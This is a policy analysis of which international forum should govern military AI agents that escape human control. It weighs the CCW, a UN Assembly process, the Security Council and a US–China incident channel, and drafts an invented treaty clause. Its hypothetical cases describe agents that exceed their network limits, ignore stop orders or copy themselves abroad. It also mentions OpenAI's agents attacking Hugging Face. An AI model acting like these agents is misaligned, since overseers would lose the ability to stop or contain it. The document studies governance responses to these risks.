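The three test cases suggest six requirements for a forum. Its mandate must cover software that is not a weapon, in peacetime as well as war, because none of the three systems fires a weapon. Its members should include the United States and China, which produce most frontier models, and the other nuclear powers, but also the countries where a stray agent might end up. It needs people who can read an agent's logs and tell a misaligned agent from a badly configured one. Those logs will be secret, so a government must be able to share part of them without showing them to every member. The forum must act quickly enough to affect a crisis that lasts ninety minutes, and it needs some power to compel a state to stop a system, report on it or admit investigators.

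These requirements conflict. An assembly of 193 states cannot keep information confidential, but a channel between two governments would not represent a neutral country whose telephone network failed in the incident. A forum with power over armed forces will struggle to attract the states with the strongest militaries. Speed is very important when responding to an incident but hardly matters when writing rules, so the best forum for one task may be a poor choice for the other.

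### Where governments want to discuss it

Most governments that spoke at the CCW's preparatory meeting in September 2026 wanted work on autonomous weapons to continue under the CCW, according to the United Nations transcript. They agree much less about the rest of military AI.

The United States opposes UN authority over AI almost everywhere else. In February, it and Paraguay were the only states to vote against the appointment of the UN's scientific panel, while 117 voted in favour (AP, 2026). In October it took the view that the UN was not the right place to discuss "superintelligence in the military domain", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* ("Digital warfare and military AI"). But in Geneva its delegate asked for more CCW sessions each year, subgroups of legal and technical specialists, and voluntary exchanges on how states apply the law. *The U.S. and China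 are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a first AI dialogue between the two countries, held while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. The US seems willing to discuss AI where it has a veto or where only one other government takes part.

China wants rules on autonomous weapons to develop inside the CCW, by consensus. It seems to favour a larger international role on AI in general. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He also accused certain major powers of a "quest for digital hegemony", quoted in dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. These positions leave open where Beijing would discuss a Chinese military agent that had escaped.

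The clearest proposal comes from Russia, whose Foreign Ministry (2025) said in October 2025 that the CCW's expert group was the best forum for discussing military AI in general, not just autonomous weapons. In September 2026 Russia's delegate said that moving talks on autonomous weapons to another forum would be counterproductive. Russia also sees no need for new restrictions and can block them in the CCW, which decides by consensus, so it may value that rule as much as the group's expertise.

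European governments spread the subject across more forums. Britain called the CCW "uniquely suited" to autonomous weapons, and its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. France wants an international framework for AI and would accept a mandate to negotiate on autonomous weapons. Austria presses for a CCW protocol on autonomous weapons and sponsors the General Assembly's resolutions on them. The EU told the Assembly's disarmament committee that humans must control military AI.

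The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, took the same position in the committee, but its members disagree about the purpose of the talks. India wants the CCW to keep deliberating and opposes "parallel mandates". South Africa wants the CCW to negotiate, and warns that spreading the discussions over several forums would deepen divisions. Pakistan stressed that the matter is urgent because armed forces already use AI to identify targets.

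South Korea also warned against fragmenting the work on autonomous weapons. Yet it co-sponsors the separate Assembly process on military AI, so it evidently regards autonomous weapons and military AI as different subjects.

### Four existing forums

| Criterion | Wider CCW mandate | Permanent Assembly process | Security Council | US–China or nuclear-power talks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unarmed systems | Doubtful | Covered if military | Covered if they threaten peace | Covered if the parties wish |
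| States that matter | US, China, Russia and India take part | All invited, but the US stayed away in 2026 | Five permanent members and ten others | The leading powers, few third countries |
| Technical competence | Legal and military; subgroups possible | Small secretariat | None of its own | National institutes could help |
| Secret information | Unlikely | Unlikely | Private briefings possible | Best prospect |
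| Speed | Two weeks of meetings a year | A few days a year | Hours | Minutes, if staffed |
| Power to act | A protocol would bind states that join | Recommendations | Can bind all states, subject to veto | Each can stop its own systems |

Widening the CCW's mandate for 2027 and 2028 to include loss of control would come closest to Russia's stated view, although Russia has not asked for this and the option is inferred from the evidence. The main obstacle is that the treaty covers conventional weapons. Panama suggested exploring Article 8, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol. But Article 8 provides for protocols on further categories of conventional weapons, and a delivery planner is not one. The parties could perhaps stretch the mandate to targeting software that feeds data to a weapon. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop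 international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president expects the new talks to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can regulate, which leaves little room for anything else.

A major advantage of the CCW is that American, Chinese, Russian and Indian delegates have worked there for years on one text. The technical subgroups that the United States suggested could also bring in people who test AI models. But the expert group had only 30 days of formal meetings in three years. It could write a rule for weapons that escape human control, but it could not help anyone during an incident.

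António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made the best-known proposal for an Assembly process. According to Bruun and colleagues, his 2025 report recommended steps towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. Vestner and Cleobury think a permanent forum is possible. Neither they nor Guterres specifically assigned loss of control to such a process or forum, so this option, too, is partly our own construction.

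Cyber security shows how a permanent Assembly process might work. In 2025 states agreed on a Global Mechanism for cyber security, with five areas of work that include threats, international law and help for countries with less capacity. By the following autumn, PressAfrik reports, its members were arguing over a Russian draft resolution that favoured a binding treaty based on national sovereignty. Ukraine accused Russia of trying to control the mechanism from outside because it could not do so from within. A permanent forum would keep military AI on the agenda every year, but it would not prevent disputes of this kind.

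Many governments may also have little to say about military AI yet. Bruun and colleagues note that 73 states sent the secretary-general their views on autonomous weapons in 2024, while 31 sent views on military AI a year later. They take this as a sign that states have more capacity to address autonomous weapons, or at least more developed positions on them.

The Security Council is the only candidate that can order a state to do something. Its members have shown some interest, and four of them issued a joint statement on AI and international security at the end of 2025, according to Pytlak's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. It is less clear whether the Council suits the subject, which is the question behind Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026).

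On 23 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council. Dario Amodei of Anthropic came closer than anyone else to proposing that a security forum take on this task. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), he named misuse and loss of control as the two main global risks and called them important questions for the Council. He suggested narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and evaluation systems that keep pace with the technology. He also wanted international reporting of serious safety incidents and "common global standards for testing AI models for loss of control risks", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

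The other speakers had different priorities. Clément Delangue, whose company had been attacked by OpenAI's agents in July, agreed that the world needs stronger standards for disclosing incidents, but he thought the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI. According to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, Bengio described a threat that no member of the Council "can contain alone".

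Press accounts of Amodei's speech do not record him asking the Council to oversee armed forces. A common test for base models would be useful, but it would not cover versions that a ministry had adapted.

The American reply left little room even for the civilian half. Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying that dialogue "in this forum and in others cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, he supported international dialogue on emerging technologies as long as it did not lead to a global regulator.

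The Council might still be able to pass a measure like resolution 1540, which in 2004 obliged every state to pass laws that keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution could oblige every state to shut down any AI model that runs on its territory without permission. No one seems to have proposed this, but it would suit the case of the logistics agent that copies itself abroad. The permanent members might accept it because the duty would fall mainly on the country that hosts the copy, not on their own armed forces. It would not help with a cyber agent that belonged to a permanent member, since that member could veto any binding resolution against itself. In the escalation case, the ambassadors might not receive instructions within the ninety minutes.

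The idea of talks between the United States and China came from the two governments themselves, and the incident channel they announced in September is the most practical result so far. Before the announcement, according to Arab News, they had discussed notification of AI incidents that reach a national security level. A military AI agent that escaped human control would plausibly qualify. But neither government has said that the channel is responsible for such cases, so treating it as the responsible forum is also an interpretation.

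Two governments can exchange sensitive information without showing it to anyone else, and each can switch off its own systems without a treaty. But either can also break off talks, as China did in July 2024 when it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan. The AI channel grew out of trade diplomacy, and it could also be suspended in the kind of crisis where it would be needed.

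Third countries take no part in such talks. The neutral country in the first test case would depend on one of the two powers choosing to tell it about the break-in. Adding Russia, Britain and France would bring together the five recognised nuclear-weapon states but still leave out India and Pakistan, which could easily be the rivals in the escalation case.

### Dividing the task

Governments already discuss military AI in several places, but nobody planned this arrangement with loss of control in mind. Bruun and colleagues describe a growing recognition that AI's effects on peace and security need a "multifaceted response", which describes the diplomacy fairly but does not assign any duties. An explicit division would assign them in writing. No government has proposed one for loss of control, so the following version is also hypothetical.

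The CCW's next instrument would cover armed systems. The Assembly's dialogue on military AI would cover unarmed agents and advisory systems, and its cyber mechanism could handle requests for help removing an agent from a network. The US–China channel, and any nuclear dialogue that follows, would deal with escalation. Civilian regulators would remain responsible for the base model.

All of these forums would need much the same technical knowledge, so a joint technical body could serve both the civilian and the military side. It would develop tests and keep records of incidents but not write rules. Amodei has already asked for common tests, and Ermert reports a hope that states might agree on a database of incidents involving military AI.

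The joint body would have to examine both civilian and military models, which the UN's scientific panel is not allowed to do. The joint body might therefore be easier to set up outside the UN, as a network of national institutes. Kratsios told the Council that international cooperation should focus on sharing best practices, and the United States would find it harder to object to a body that did only that.

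Seismologists' work on detecting nuclear tests is an encouraging precedent. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientific experts, who worked out how to detect underground tests and ran trial monitoring networks. By the time governments concluded the test ban treaty in 1996, many of the methods were ready. Like the comparison with nuclear accidents, this one is imperfect, because a stray AI agent may send out no signal that other countries can detect.

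An incident database would also have trouble keeping its contributors anonymous. If only three or four armed forces run cyber agents, removing the country's name from a report conceals little. Contributors could still report the technical cause alone, so that others can test for the same fault.

### A sample clause

The following wording is invented. It tries to cover the misbehaving agent and the escaped copy in one text:

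> 1. Before using an AI system for military purposes, a State shall set written limits on which networks the system may access, where it may operate and what it may do, and shall keep a means of stopping it that the system cannot alter.
>
> 2. If the system exceeds those limits or does not obey an order to stop, and this may affect another State, the operating State shall notify that State within 24 hours of when it knew or should have known, and shall supply the information needed to remove the system.
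>
> 3. A State that learns of such a system running on its territory without permission shall stop it, preserve the evidence and not use the copy.
>
> 4. These duties apply in peace and war, whether or not the system is a weapon.

The clause would apply as soon as the cyber agent broke into the telephone company, and no lawyer would have to decide whether cutting the telephones was an attack. Because the clause includes the words "should have known", the 24 hours could start when a properly supervised unit would have noticed the break-in, which might be many hours before the company complained. Without those words, a unit that never looked at its logs would never have to notify anyone.

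For the logistics agent, paragraph 3 gives the ministry a right to the host country's help, which no existing rule does. But the ministry can notify the right country only if it knows where the copy went. The host may also be tempted to keep the copy, because it contains a foreign defence ministry's model and supply data. The host could shut down the running copy, study the weights in private and report truthfully that the system had stopped.

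The clause misses the two obedient advisers completely, since both stay within their limits. Rival states would need a separate rule, for example:

> A party that raises its military readiness after a warning from an AI system shall, if the other party asks, say which activity prompted the change. Both parties shall then hold their readiness at its current level for fifteen minutes while their duty officers speak.

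This might have stopped the escalation in the third test case at the fuel trucks. Without the fifteen-minute limit, a state that really was planning an attack could use the conversation to delay its victim's response. Some general staffs would consider even fifteen minutes too long.

The main clause has other loopholes. Each state writes its own limits, so a unit that authorised its agent to enter "any network relevant to the mission" would rarely have to report anything. The clause does not cover deliberate spying, and no large power would sign it if it did. It may also not cover agents run by civilian intelligence services, depending on how governments interpret "military purposes".

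Every forum that adopted the text would also weaken it. The CCW would probably delete the reference to systems that are not weapons. The Assembly could keep that reference but would have to change "shall" to "should". The United States and China could keep both the reference and "shall" in a bilateral agreement, but the host country's duty to help would then apply only if the copy was in one of those two countries.

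### One home or several

The main argument for a single forum is that it makes responsibility clear. A government that loses control of an AI agent knows whom to contact, and the forum cannot pass the problem on. With several forums, a reluctant government can say in each that the subject belongs in another. Russia already directs the discussion of military AI to a group whose mandate covers only lethal autonomous weapons. Small states have a more practical objection to multiple forums: they lack the diplomats to follow every process. Bruun and colleagues point out that some have no mission in Geneva at all.

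However, if a single forum has the whole task, its most reluctant member can block everything. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that any forum has a 30% chance of adopting the rules put before it. If one forum handles the whole problem, there is a 30% chance that all of it is covered and a 70% chance that none of it is. If four forums each take a quarter of the problem and decide independently, the chance that at least one adopts its rules is 76%, but the chance that all four do is less than 1%.

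On average, each arrangement covers 30% of the problem, so the choice depends partly on how useful an incomplete set of rules is. For loss of control, incomplete rules are fairly useful because the failures are largely separate. A rule that stops armed drones from exceeding their orders helps even if nobody has agreed on what to do about escaped copies of an AI system.

The assumptions behind the calculation are less solid. The forums are not independent, since the same few powers sit in nearly all of them and a government that opposes a rule in one will often oppose it in the next, which reduces the advantage of having several. But a narrow rule is usually easier to accept than a comprehensive one. The United States objects to a general UN role in military AI but was ready to discuss technical subgroups on autonomous weapons and an incident channel with China.

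States can also avoid a veto by negotiating a treaty outside the forum. They did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and Bruun and colleagues consider it possible for autonomous weapons. Many states would take part, since 163 called for negotiations on autonomous weapons in an Assembly resolution in October 2026, according to the ICRC statement quoted in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). But the United States, Russia and China have joined neither of the earlier treaties. A mine ban still helps civilians in the countries that accept it, whereas a treaty on military AI agents without the United States and China would not cover most of them.

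Supporters of dividing the task among several forums also argue that different failures need different experts. Targeting lawyers can deal with an armed drone but not with an AI system copied to a rented server, and neither they nor a cloud engineer would be much help in calming two military headquarters. This is true, but the veto is a better reason to divide the task, because one organisation can employ different experts. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, has separate staff for reactor safety and weapons inspections.

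Dividing the task could keep the main advantage of a single forum if one forum took every incident that the others did not accept. That forum would be the Assembly's dialogue on military AI, which has the broadest military mandate and the most members. The dialogue could not make anyone act, and the United States might not attend. But the joint technical body could give the dialogue a yearly list of incidents that no forum's rules had covered, and delegates could use the list to decide which rule to write next.

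If the United States, China and Russia would all accept the same broad forum, giving it the whole task would probably be better than dividing the task. At present the multilateral forum that all three defend is the CCW, and they defend it for discussing weapons. It is therefore easier to start by dividing the task, because the first parts could go to talks that those governments already attend.
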